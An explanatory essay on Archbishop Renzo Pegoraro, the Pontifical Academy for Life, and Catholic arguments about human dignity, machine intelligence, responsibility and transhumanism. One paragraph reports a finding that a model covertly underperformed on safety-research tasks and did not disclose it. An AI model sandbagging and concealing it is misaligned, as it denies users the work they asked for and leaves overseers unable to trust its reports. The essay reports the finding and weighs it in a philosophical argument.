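# Renzo Pegoraro on human dignity, transhumanism and the limits of machine intelligence

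## Pegoraro, the Academy for Life and their idea of the person

Renzo Pegoraro is an Italian physician, Catholic archbishop and bioethicist. Since May 2025 he has been president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory body on bioethics, whose members come from many countries and are not all Catholic. He argues that artificial intelligence can help people but cannot judge what is right or human, and that technology has to serve the whole person. His argument rests on an account of the human being that is much older than computers. He shares that account with the Academy, Vatican departments and popes, whose statements do not all carry the same authority.

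### Career

Pegoraro earned a degree in medicine and surgery from the University of Padua, in his home city, in November 1985 and became a priest in 1989, according to the curriculum vitae in the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2025). He received a licentiate in moral theology from the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome in 1990 and later a diploma in bioethics from the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart.

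Since then he has spent most of his working life teaching and serving on committees in medical ethics, and none of it in computer science. According to the profile in Diocesi di Padova's *Nomina episcopale per mons. Renzo Pegoraro* (2026), he lectured on bioethics at the Theological Faculty of Triveneto from 1994 to 2022, taught nursing ethics at the Bambino Gesù children's hospital in Rome from 2000, and helped run the Lanza Foundation, an ethics research centre in Padua, for two decades. He also chaired ethics committees on clinical trials and clinical practice, sat on Italy's national health council from 2000 to 2002, and presided over two European societies for the philosophy and ethics of medicine.

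Benedict XVI made Pegoraro chancellor of the Academy from 1 September 2011. The chancellor helps the president to govern and can stand in for him, so Pegoraro had helped to run the Academy for almost fourteen years when Leo XIV promoted him to president on 27 May 2025. The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026) lists his appointment as titular bishop of Gabi, with the personal title of archbishop, under 25 March 2026. A titular bishop takes the name of a diocese that no longer functions, so he has the rank of bishop without a diocese to govern. Catholic-Hierarchy, a database of bishops, gives 21 June 2026 as the date of his ordination. In a letter that the Pontifical Academy for Life (2026) issued on the day of the appointment, Pegoraro wrote that in Padua he had become a doctor and a priest and had learned to care for a humanity wounded in body and soul.

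### The Academy and its statutes

John Paul II founded the Academy in February 1994 with Jérôme Lejeune, a French geneticist and specialist in Down syndrome who became its first president (Aleteia, 2026). Abortion law was the pressing issue at the time. Lejeune had the members sign a declaration that "for us every human being is a person" and that the embryo and the dying adult are one and the same human being, according to the part reprinted by Catholic News Agency.

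Francis (2016), in *Statutes of the Pontifical Academy for Life*, kept the founding aim of defending and promoting the value of human life and the dignity of the person. He widened the Academy's field of study to include care for dignity at every stage of life, respect between the sexes and the generations, and a "human ecology" that would restore the balance between people and the rest of creation. Members would serve renewable five-year terms instead of for life, and were to be chosen without regard to religion. New members no longer had to sign a declaration, as The Boston Pilot reported in *Pope issues new statutes for Pontifical Academy for Life*. They still commit to defending life and dignity as the Church understands them, and can lose their seat if they publicly and deliberately contradict those principles.

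Catholic conservatives objected to the reform, especially to the appointment of some members who supported abortion rights. Pegoraro defended the wider agenda when he took over. In *Pope Leo XIV wants to prioritize AI*, he told Religion News Service that abortion and euthanasia are two challenges facing the Church, "but there are also others", and that the Academy would keep to the path of the Magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and the bishops. Leo XIV has so far kept Francis's design. Aleteia reported that the new statutes he signed in February 2026 make only marginal changes, mainly adding a class of non-academic "supporters".

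Technology has filled much of the wider agenda. The members meet in a general assembly each year, and several of these meetings prepared the ground for what Pegoraro now argues:

- In 2019 they discussed robots and the ethics of using them.
- In 2020 they took up artificial intelligence.
- In 2023 their subject was converging technologies, meaning biotechnology, nanotechnology, information technology and cognitive science in combination.
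- In 2024 they turned to the human being, and to what the word "human" still means when technology can alter so much.

The 2025 assembly had a broader title, "The End of the World? Crises, Responsibilities, Hopes". The first assembly under Pegoraro's presidency, in February 2026, dealt with the sustainability of health systems.

### Dignity, body and soul, the whole person

In September 2025, Leo XIV gave a reason for an ethics body to begin with what a human being is rather than with rules for machines. He told members of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, which is separate from the Academy for Life, that "an exclusively ethical approach" to AI is not enough, because ethics needs a view of the human being. Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026) reports the remark. Theologians call such a view an anthropology, so Christian anthropology is the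 Christian account of what a human being is.

The clearest recent statement of this idea of the person in connection with AI is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025. The note starts from the unity of body and soul. It describes spirit and matter as forming a single nature, so the soul is not a separate thing housed in the body, and a human being ordinarily comes to know things through the body. The note also describes people as made for communion with one another and with God, so that even intelligence develops in the company of others: "We learn with others, and we learn through others."

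Pegoraro told Religion News Service that individual autonomy deserves recognition and respect, but that "autonomy is relational" because people are responsible for one another's health and for those who are struggling.

"Whole person" is shorthand for this picture of the human being as body, mind, spirit and relationships together. It excludes any description that stops at a set of functions or a file of data. (Vatican authors often write "integral" to mean "whole".) Someone who judges a technology by its effect on the whole person has to ask not only whether it performs a task faster or more accurately, but also what it does to the person's body, relationships and freedom.

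In Catholic teaching, human dignity is the worth every person has by being human. Nobody earns it, and illness or failure cannot take it away. The Holy See teaches that an unborn child, an unconscious person and an old person who is suffering all have full dignity, even though they cannot exercise their abilities, because God made human beings in his own image. It sees a particular danger in talking about human and artificial intelligence as if they were the same kind of thing. If intelligence is a matter of output, it becomes natural to rank people by output too, and to place those who produce little at the bottom.

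The Australian philosopher Peter Singer disputes this claim. He has argued for decades that a being's moral standing depends on capacities such as feeling pain or having a sense of its own future, and that membership of the human species counts for no more in itself than membership of a race. Catholics reply that if worth depended on capacities, it would come in degrees, and newborns and people with severe brain damage would have less of it. Singer largely accepts that consequence, but most people do not. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 affirms the inherent dignity of all members of the human family without mentioning God. A secular reader can therefore share the Academy's conclusion about human beings while rejecting its theology, but then needs another explanation of where that dignity comes from.

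The claim that every human being has dignity does not rule out the possibility that something else, including an AI, could have comparable worth. To rule that out, the Academy needs further premises about bodies, conscience and relationships.

### Which texts carry which authority

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is the Academy's best-known work on the subject and the least binding on Catholics. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, Pegoraro's predecessor as president, helped to launch it in February 2020. It is a voluntary pledge, and Microsoft, IBM and Cisco are among the companies that have signed. Signatories accept six principles:

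| Principle | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Transparency | People can get an explanation of how a system works |
| Inclusion | Designers consider the needs of all human beings |
| Responsibility | Those who design and deploy a system answer for it |
| Impartiality | Developers neither create bias nor act on it |
| Reliability | The system works dependably |
| Security and privacy | The system is secure and respects its users' privacy |

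The Call's promoters also popularized the word "algorethics", which means building ethical principles into algorithms from the design stage instead of adding them after harm has occurred.

Companies can evade a pledge of this kind, and some of the sharpest doubts about ethical codes have come from within the Church. Bishop Antonio Staglianò, who heads the Academy of Theology, was speaking of codes of ethics in general when he told reporters in May 2026 that profit-driven technology companies would "manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it", as Catholic News Service reported. Leo XIV (2026) made a milder version of the point on 30 October in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to a meeting on AI that Pegoraro's Academy had organised. He said that many of the right principles are already known, but that the world lacks institutions able to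 put them into practice, with shared standards and independent oversight.

*Antiqua et nova* is official teaching and ranks higher than the Call. Two departments of the Vatican's central administration issued it, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, and Francis approved it before publication. It is addressed especially to parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. The Academy for Life did not issue it, but Pegoraro has recommended it for its "criteria for discernment".

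An encyclical, a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church, carries even more authority. Catholics owe serious assent to its teaching, even where the pope defines no dogma. Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He dated it 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, the encyclical on industrial labour that opened modern Catholic social teaching. Leo XIV treats the equal dignity of all human beings as a foundation of that teaching, and later discusses transhumanism and posthumanism by name. He writes that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human", as quoted in Millennial's *50 Quotes from Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

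Catholics have no such duty to accept a speech by the Academy's president. Francis gave the Academy a "primarily scientific role", which is to study, train people and inform Church leaders of its results. His statutes do not empower the president to teach in the Church's name. They provide for an ecclesiastical counsellor to check that the Academy's statements agree with doctrine. The post stays vacant when the president or chancellor is a cleric, presumably because he can check them himself. Pegoraro's promotion to archbishop did not change this, since a bishop teaches with authority those in his care and a titular bishop has no diocese. Catholics are bound by the doctrine he repeats, that every human being has dignity, because the Church teaches it, but they are free to disagree with him about what AI can do or how governments should regulate data.

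Pegoraro seems to see the relation in much the same way, with the Academy as an adviser to the pope. In July 2025, before the encyclical existed, he said that the Academy could make "an important contribution to the development of the papal Magisterium".

### Priorities on taking office

Pegoraro discussed AI in two interviews during his first months as president. "We must ensure that AI keeps a human-centered approach," he told Religion News Service. Hardly anyone in the industry would reject that phrase, so on its own it commits him to little. He was more specific in written answers for Catholic News Service's *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*. Asked about robots in the care of old people, he called the progress extraordinary but said that the needs of the sick person come first and that technology "must not become an end in itself".

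His position on war is less clear. Religion News Service reported, in paraphrase, that he described the Rome Call as opposed to the military application of AI, though none of its six principles mentions weapons. Recent popes have been more specific. Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Leo XIV repeated this in his October address and urged governments towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Neither statement rules out an army using AI to schedule its supply trucks, but a paraphrase of one sentence is not enough to tell whether Pegoraro would accept that use.

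When Catholic News Service asked Pegoraro to name the single most urgent bioethical issue and the biggest AI issue, he answered both with the management of data, including its use and storage, and the aims of what he called the "Big Companies". He argued that these firms' wealth is the data people themselves put on the internet, and that the same technologies that help people live more fully can also supply "terrible tools for control and manipulation". He treated the issue as part of what the Academy calls global bioethics, which includes the social and environmental conditions of life. He said the European Union and the United Nations had taken up the question but that this was not enough, and he called for a worldwide debate and "a grand coalition aimed at the respect of data".

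He did not say what respect for data would require. It might mean stricter consent, limits on how long firms keep records, or some form of ownership by the people concerned, each of which would lead to quite different laws. The link with his idea of the person is clearer. Leo XIV illustrated it in October with the case of someone who risks being reduced to a mere piece of data when their name goes on a list of suspects or into a border-control database. In the Academy's view, the wrong goes beyond a breach of privacy, because officials may then judge the record and lose sight of the human being.

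Pegoraro's Academy for Life has been part of the Vatican's Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence since 2026. The Vatican announced the commission, which brings together four dicasteries and three pontifical academies, on 16 May. It first met on 17 June, according to *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), published by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which coordinates the work for the first year. The first tasks under discussion were mapping existing initiatives, listing themes, and drafting guidelines for the use of AI inside the Holy See.

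## What separates a person from a machine

Pegoraro (2023) discussed bodies, conscience and relationships in *The Ethics of AI in the Care for Life*, a lecture he gave at Anáhuac University in Mexico on 25 January 2023, while he was still the Academy's chancellor. He spent most of the lecture on health care and the Rome Call. Near the end, he briefly addressed the difference between people and machines, leaving some steps of his reasoning unstated.

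Much of Pegoraro's account comes from a two-page article published in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 11 May 2020, which he recommended to his audience. In Mexico he repeated, almost word for word, some of the sentences quoted in Our Sunday Visitor's *Papal academy fosters ethics, multidisciplinary alliances in AI debate*. The ideas are not his alone, since the summary in Salesian Pontifical University's *Contributions from the Catholic Church to ethical reflections in the digital era* lists eight authors, beginning with Edoardo Sinibaldi of the Italian Institute of Technology and ending with Pegoraro and Paglia. They organised their reflection around embodiment, agency and intelligence, and described the Christian attitude to innovation as confident and welcoming.

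### Body, agency and intelligence

Embodiment means having a body and living through it. In Pegoraro's account, the human body has biological, psychological and sociocultural dimensions. A blush involves all three. Blood rushes to the face, the person feels embarrassed, and the embarrassment makes sense only among people who share some rule about how to behave. Machines have no body of this kind, and Pegoraro worries mostly that living among them may tempt people to treat the human body as mere biology and forget the unity of the person.

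Pegoraro grants that machines have strong and relevant abilities in agency, the power to act, but he denies that they can question the criteria they decide by. A bank's program can rank applicants by how likely they are to repay a loan. A loan officer can also ask whether likely repayment is a fair test for someone who has just fled a war, and she may change her mind about what fairness requires. Pegoraro calls this area of critical self-reflection moral conscience. Moral discernment, in his sense, is judging what is right in a case while remaining able to question one's own principles. He argues that a machine can calculate and offer solutions, but that this process is different from moral discernment.

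His third point is that machine intelligence differs from human intelligence. A machine, he said, is "not explaining but describing a correlation", and it has "no memory but record". A parish register, for example, holds the date of a funeral but has no memory of it, as the widow does. He added that machines register sights and sounds without seeing or hearing, and that people should reconsider their habit of describing machines in words taken from human experience. The Holy See's *Antiqua et nova* repeats the warning, because children who get used to chatbots may start to treat their teachers as dispensers of information.

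The warning is useful when a company sells a chatbot as a friend. It is weaker as an argument, because the replacement words can also mislead. "Record" suits a database, which keeps an exact copy of what somebody typed in. A large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, keeps few such copies. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and the model uses them to reconstruct facts when a user asks, sometimes wrongly. Human memory also reconstructs facts and makes mistakes. The word "record" hides this similarity, though the similarity does not mean that a model remembers as a widow does.

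### Later statements

In November 2025 Pegoraro and the Belgian physician Bernard Ars signed a text for a medical congress, the Vatican's *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025). Besides rules for doctors, it contains a general claim: techniques that rest on computation have "many epistemological and logical limits", and so cannot replace every facet of human thought. (An epistemological limit is a limit on what a method allows anyone to know.)

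Pegoraro and Ars do not say which limits they mean. The best-known logical limits come from theorems proved in the 1930s. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds escape Gödel's limit, because a person can see the truth of a statement that a machine cannot prove. Most logicians disagree. To see that truth, the person has to know that the machine's rules are consistent, and nobody could be sure of this for rules complicated enough to match a human mind. The theorems therefore do not show that people are free of the limits that apply to computers.

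The statement also attributes to the new devices a "specific and unprecedented form of agency". This need not be a retreat from the lecture, because Pegoraro can grant machines a limited kind of agency and still deny them moral agency. A program that moves money or books flights acts in the limited sense that it brings about events nobody specified step by step. *Robots and AI are not one moral category* makes the related point that a robot of modest intelligence can still obstruct or restrain someone. *Antiqua et nova* defines a moral agent as one that exercises freedom in its decisions and accepts the consequences.

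On 25 May 2026 Pegoraro opened a conference at the Lateran Palace in Rome, organised by the Academy and the consulting firm Deloitte. According to Rome Call's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026), he called AI "a precious aid" that cannot decide on its own what is right, what is human or what deserves protection. "This responsibility remains ours," he added. "Cannot decide" may mean that AI lacks the ability, or that people must not leave the decision to it. His remark about responsibility suggests the second meaning, which someone could accept even if they thought that AI reasons well about ethics.

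Leo XIV had gone further in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. In paragraph 99, part of the third chapter, *Technology and Dominance*, he writes that AI systems have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not mature through relationships. He also writes that they lack a moral conscience, since they "do not judge good and evil" or bear responsibility for consequences. He describes what people call learning in a machine as "statistical adaptation based on data and feedback". He is more cautious in the preceding paragraph, where he warns that statements about AI go out of date quickly and that the internal workings of these systems remain largely unknown even to their designers. That admission is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that AI systems feel anything.

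In his October address to the Academy's meeting on AI, Leo XIV quoted part of paragraph 99 and applied it to law. He objected to current proposals to give AI systems rights or even legal personhood, saying this could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity.

These texts mix three claims that need different evidence: that machines cannot do certain things, that they do not experience anything, and that they cannot bear responsibility.

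### What machines can do

Mathematics is a hard test for the idea that machines correlate but do not explain, because a proof gives the reasons a statement must be true. In November 2026, an AI research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the advantage of quantum computers over ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed it, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Pegoraro could reply that only the experts understood the proof. But the machine produced the chain of reasoning they understood, so "describing a correlation" is a poor description of what it did.

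Moral reasoning is closer to his real concern, and the evidence there is mixed. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, had Americans rate advice on ethical dilemmas from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The raters slightly preferred the model's advice. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a dilemma could reverse the decision. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies. Neither study tested whether a model can question its principles, since a model may give good advice by applying the usual ones well.

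OpenAI's report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, against about 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities work. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse. The drop coincided with ethical doubts on the model's part, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. A machine that does less than instructed, apparently on ethical grounds, is not simply carrying out its user's criteria, but it may still be following others from its training. People also get their first principles from others, however, and usually question one principle by appealing to another, so this alone does not separate the model from a person. The concealment is better evidence for Pegoraro, because someone who objects in conscience is normally expected to say so.

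Self-reflection also requires some access to one's own states. Jack Lindsey (2025), of the AI company Anthropic, tested for this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about one time in five. That is far too unreliable for an examination of conscience, but it suggests at least some self-monitoring.

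Pegoraro said without qualification in his lecture that machines are incapable of critical self-reflection. Two years later, the Vatican made the safer claim that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". Because that claim is about the current state of technology, better technology could overturn it.

### Whether a machine could experience anything

Success at a task does not show whether the system performing it feels anything. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has any, so those sentences are weak evidence either way.

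The main philosophical case for conscious machines is functionalism, the view that a state's role, not its material, makes it a mental state. On this view, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that makes a creature want the injury to stop, so anything with states related in the right way would feel pain, whether it was made of cells or silicon.

The philosopher David Chalmers supported a version of this in 1995 with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and she goes on describing the bright red of a tomato. If silicon cannot support experience, her experience either vanishes at one particular chip, which seems arbitrary, or fades gradually. If it fades, she would at some stage see a dull pink while sincerely reporting a bright red, with nothing wrong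 in her reasoning. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the right organisation is enough for experience. The argument assumes that chips could copy everything relevant that neurons do. It also gives little reason to think that today's language models feel anything, because they are not organised like a brain.

*Antiqua et nova* replies that an emotion is a way in which the whole person relates to the world, with the body playing a central part. Some neuroscientists hold a secular version of this view, in which feelings begin in an organism's regulation of its own body, and hunger or fear exists because the organism can die. A chatbot has nothing comparable at stake. That is a good reason to doubt that present systems feel anything, but a functionalist can accept it and say that an engineer would have to reproduce the body too.

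Agency also depends less on the body than the lecture suggests. Gangopadhyay and Pichler (2024), in *Embodiment and agency in a digital world*, argue that some ways people engage with the world, notably through digital technology, can be described without reference to their bodies. Those people still have bodies. Angels are a stronger counterexample, because in Catholic doctrine they are personal beings with intelligence and will but no bodies. A Catholic can therefore accept Pegoraro's view that a person needs a body only if it is limited to human persons.

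Some Catholics therefore base the distinction on the soul. In *La sfida dell'IA ripropone la domanda sull'uomo*, published by Daily Compass, Tommaso Scandroglio argues that abstraction, moral judgement, self-awareness and freedom cannot come from a material cause, and that AI consists only of matter. If he is right, engineering cannot produce a mind, and neither AI's lack of a body nor any experiment is relevant to the question. Anyone who doubts that human thought needs an immaterial cause will see no reason to accept his conclusion about machines.

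### Who can bear responsibility

The claim about responsibility would hold even if AI reasoned well. Suppose a machine judged cases as well as the best human judge but felt nothing. A court could order its owner to switch it off or retrain it, but the machine could not regret a wrong verdict or suffer a penalty for it, so there would be nobody to blame.

If the machine also had experiences, and cared about what it had done, it would be hard to deny it some responsibility without appealing to the soul. The people around it would still be responsible too, just as employers answer for much of what their employees do at work, although the employees are responsible adults. The Holy See applies the same reasoning to AI when it holds users responsible for the power they have delegated. "This responsibility remains ours" would therefore still be true if machines became conscious, but the stronger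 claim that responsibility could never belong to anyone else would no longer hold.

Secular philosophers have also defended the stronger claim. *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics* builds on Immanuel Kant's idea of dignity and holds that only human persons are responsible for whatever the digital future brings. However, it assumes human dignity and free agency without proving them.

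Legal personhood does not require an inner life. Companies can own property and be sued, and nobody thinks they feel pain. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, partly so that victims could get compensation. The idea that machines have no inner life does not defeat such a proposal. The Pope's October objection is stronger, because a company has directors and assets, while an AI system with legal personhood and no money of its own could shield the firm that built it from liability.

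A dispute in mathematics shows that responsibility for an AI's work currently falls on the company behind it. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that a central theory of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined, and a committee of outside experts accepted it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Michael Douglas, David Gross and colleagues complained that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. OpenAI has to answer that complaint, whatever the model contributed.

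Cases are harder when nobody could have foreseen what a system would do. Leo XIV concedes in *Technology and Dominance* that opaque systems make it harder to assign responsibility, and asks for someone to be accountable at every stage from design to use. Similarly, the law already often makes keepers of dangerous animals pay for harm the animals cause, even if the keepers were careful. Someone can therefore owe compensation without having done anything wrong, but this is a narrower kind of responsibility than the one Pegoraro connects with conscience.

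### Infants, dementia and shared life

Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia cannot question the criteria they decide by. If this ability is what makes someone a person, they do not seem to qualify, and a sufficiently capable machine might come closer than they do. Pegoraro would not accept that conclusion, since he ended his lecture by asking for special attention to nascent life, disabled people and the elderly.

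Catholic teaching avoids this problem by separating dignity from abilities. *Antiqua et nova* also explains how human beings can be rational by nature when some of them cannot reason. The capacity for understanding belongs to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly". A baby has that nature but has not yet developed the capacity. Dementia blocks the use of the capacity without removing it, just as a bird with a broken wing is still a flying kind of animal.

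Singer's objection to basing moral worth on species membership also applies here. A Catholic answers that a baby has a rational nature of its own, so its worth does not depend on the abilities of more intelligent members of the species. This answers the objection only if one believes that things have natures in this sense; otherwise it restates the disputed claim.

The reply protects the dignity of babies and people with dementia, but it greatly weakens the argument from abilities as an argument about worth. If a lack of self-reflection does not reduce a baby's dignity, it cannot be the reason why a machine has none, and a machine would not gain dignity by learning to reflect. In the Catholic view, a machine lacks dignity because it is an artefact, not a creature made in the image of God. Pegoraro's view of human dignity would therefore stand even if he were wrong about everything AI can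 do. Abilities still matter for deciding which tasks people should hand over to machines, and that decision can change as models improve.

Jim Al-Khalili, a physicist at the University of Surrey and a former president of the British Humanist Association, also distinguished people from machines without relying on abilities. The Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the General Assembly* (2024) lists him and Pegoraro as speakers at the Academy's press conference on 12 February 2024. In his remarks, reproduced in Catholic News World's *Vatican Hosts Conference on Humans and Technology + Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that AI will probably replicate human intelligence, intuition and creativity one day. He also wanted people to prepare for machines that might become conscious, which he thought should not cause "an identity crisis". He considered people unique partly because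 of how they deal with their physical surroundings and one another, and because of their shared cultures, history and memories.

Al-Khalili's account fits the hard cases better than self-reflection does. A baby has a place in a family before it can think about anything, and relatives can keep a woman with dementia within a shared history that she has forgotten. The account also agrees with much of what Pegoraro says about relationships, but it doesn't require a soul. However, Al-Khalili is describing what makes human life distinctive, and a distinctive life is not necessarily a more valuable one. If worth came from shared life, an abandoned child would have less worth, which contradicts what the Academy teaches.

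## The criticism of transhumanism and posthumanism

The difference between a person and a machine is harder to see once people put machines into their bodies. Transhumanists welcome that prospect. They hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and many hope for descendants with abilities that no human has now.

Posthumanism differs from transhumanism, though writers often confuse the two. *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrine office, distinguishes them by their views of human beings. Transhumanists keep the human being at the centre and want more of what people already value, such as health, memory and years of life. Posthumanists in the strict sense object to putting humans at the centre and doubt that any human form deserves preserving for its own sake.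 They are drawn to hybrids of person and machine. The word "posthuman" adds to the confusion because transhumanists use it for a being whose abilities far exceed ours, so hoping for posthumans does not make someone a posthumanist.

### The case for enhancement

Enhancement means using medicine or technology to raise a healthy person's abilities rather than treat an illness. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its best-known defence in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). *Postumano e transumano*, from the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica, traces transhumanism to the converging technologies, but Bostrom calls it an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. He wants adults to choose which technologies to use on their own bodies, and parents normally to choose for their future children. The state would intervene only against particular harms.

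Much of Bostrom's essay answers people who think that enhancement would degrade us. Leon Kass, an American bioethicist, had called for respect for "the special gift that is our own given nature". Bostrom replies that nature also gives us cancer, malaria, dementia and a readiness to murder and torture, and that sensible people refuse these when they can. Kass also cited Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as a picture of where mastery over human nature leads. But the rulers in the novel deliberately stunt most of their subjects' minds, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose.

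George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi wanted the law to treat all inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity, because they feared that an enhanced species might enslave ordinary people, or that ordinary people might strike first. Bostrom answers that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could already gang up on the shortest tenth, and that a well-organised society holds together anyway. This comparison is too reassuring, because height gives nobody much of an advantage over a police force, whereas a group that could outthink everyone else might get round the institutions too. Bostrom partly concedes this for superintelligent machines, writing that their makers should have to make a strong case that launching them would be safer than the alternative.

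Bostrom separates two meanings of dignity. One is moral status, the right to a basic level of respect. The other is excellence, which some people have more of than others. He sees no reason why a posthuman could not have both. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had warned that giving up the special status of human beings would be dangerous, and Bostrom takes him to fear that the weakest would lose their moral status. Bostrom points out that Western societies have extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to non-white people without taking it away from those who already had it.

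Bostrom is right about the history. His principle is less reassuring, because he says that dignity depends on what we are and could become, whatever our origin, but leaves late-stage Alzheimer's patients, for whom one would want an answer, to be treated separately. He later developed the second meaning of dignity by drawing on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that Kolnai had warned against just such a posthuman world.

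Children are a harder case because they do not choose to be enhanced. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that a woman who knew her parents had designed her genes might feel less free to choose her life, and might no longer be on equal terms with other people. Bostrom answers that she would have had no more say if her genes had been left to chance, and that good health and self-control would give her more options in life than they took away. He also notes that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation. That is evidence about children who learn they were conceived in a laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about children who learn that someone chose their talents.

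Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a German philosopher who teaches in Rome, criticizes Habermas from another angle. He argues that choosing a child's genes is much like raising the child, because in both cases parents shape someone who cannot yet consent. Habermas thinks a child can later challenge her upbringing but not her genome. Sorgner replies that some kinds of early upbringing are irreversible, and that some genetic changes may one day be reversible. He also holds that people have always been cyborgs, since even language is an upgrade that parents install. This stretches the meaning of "cyborg", because a child learns to speak by taking part in conversation, without any surgery.

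Sorgner is dismissive of promises of digital immortality, but he rejects the sharp division between persons and things that underlies much talk of human dignity. This puts him closer to posthumanism than most transhumanists are. Antonio Allegra's collection *Dopo di noi* includes essays by Sorgner and Laura Palazzani, an Italian philosopher of law and one of Sorgner's more careful critics.

### What Pegoraro and the Academy's speakers said

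Pegoraro and Palazzani spoke on 23 February 2023, when the Academy presented the results of its assembly on converging technologies. The Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the results of the 28th General Assembly* (2023) contains their remarks, with her name misspelt as "Palazzini".

Pegoraro, then chancellor, began with how these technologies could improve health, help the environment and relieve poverty. He then named the values that should guide judgment: the person and his or her integrity, solidarity, human life, justice and the common good. Of these, integrity bears most directly on enhancement. In medical ethics it usually means the wholeness of someone's body and mind, which a doctor needs a good reason to disturb. Pegoraro did not define it or say whether an operation requested by a healthy adult would violate it. He also called for up-to-date laws and better education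 in using the technologies.

Pegoraro did not mention transhumanism, and he does not seem to have written about it at length anywhere. His closest remark came in a television interview in May 2026, when he described the Academy's current projects. Tessa Gervasini, in *Leader of Pontifical Academy for Life offers overview of academy*, quotes him as saying that the neuroscience project deals with the "risk of enhancement or manipulation of the human being". Calling enhancement a risk and pairing it with manipulation suggests that he is suspicious of it, but one phrase is not enough to show whether he objects to every enhancement or only to reckless ones. The detailed criticism comes from other people, and he may not agree with all of it.

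Paglia was more dramatic, warning at the press conference that the new technologies could radically modify the human being. He recalled an earlier assembly at which the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro had described today's humanity as the last organic generation, with a synthetic one to follow. Paglia also listed new technologies, after nuclear weapons and the ecological crisis, among the ways humanity can now destroy itself. A year later, in remarks that Catholic News World reproduced, he spoke of a species that might disappear "through self-destruction or overcoming". After he left the presidency, Giacomo Galeazzi (2026) interviewed him in *Sento l’urgenza di un nuovo umanesimo contro Thiel e Musk* about the need for a "new humanism", because politics, ethics and law were falling behind science and technology.

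Ishiguro's remark is a forecast by one man who builds humanlike robots. Paglia's phrase also joins two different events. A nuclear war would kill people against their will, while "overcoming" might mean that people chose, over several generations, to become something else. A transhumanist would call the war a catastrophe but would see no loss in the gradual change if everyone was free. Paglia needed to argue that this change would also be a loss, and he did not do so at either press conference.

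Palazzani refused to side with either technophiles or technophobes. She wanted each case judged separately, with limits above all on changes that are radical, invasive and irreversible. Her tests include physical and psychic integrity, privacy, freedom and fair access, and she wanted new human rights to mark the boundaries. Transhumanists could accept most of this, but they would object to another of her tests, the "authenticity of what is human", because they do not think that present human nature is a standard to protect.

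Roger Strand of the University of Bergen doubted that the usual committees could enforce any such limit. Ethics boards, he said, protect participants during a research project but have little say over what society does with the results. A board could approve a safe, well-run trial of an implant without asking whether employers would one day expect their staff to have one. Strand wanted people outside the scientific and economic elites to help decide which future to aim for, and warned that societies might need generations to learn how. His doubt is a problem for both Palazzani, who wants new rights, and transhumanists, who want targeted regulation, because both proposals depend on enforcement.

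### Francis and the theologians

In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to the General Assembly*, Francis (2024) told the Academy that it is no use treating natural processes as authentically human and artificial ones as foreign to us. His address therefore gives no support to Catholics who oppose enhancement because it is unnatural. He objected instead that anyone who tries to reproduce a human being by technical means has to reduce the human being to an "aggregate of reproducible performances" that a digital code can express. He compared this to the Tower of Babel, whose builders shared a single language. He read God's scattering of languages as a kind of blessing, because it made people face their limits and learn concern for one another.

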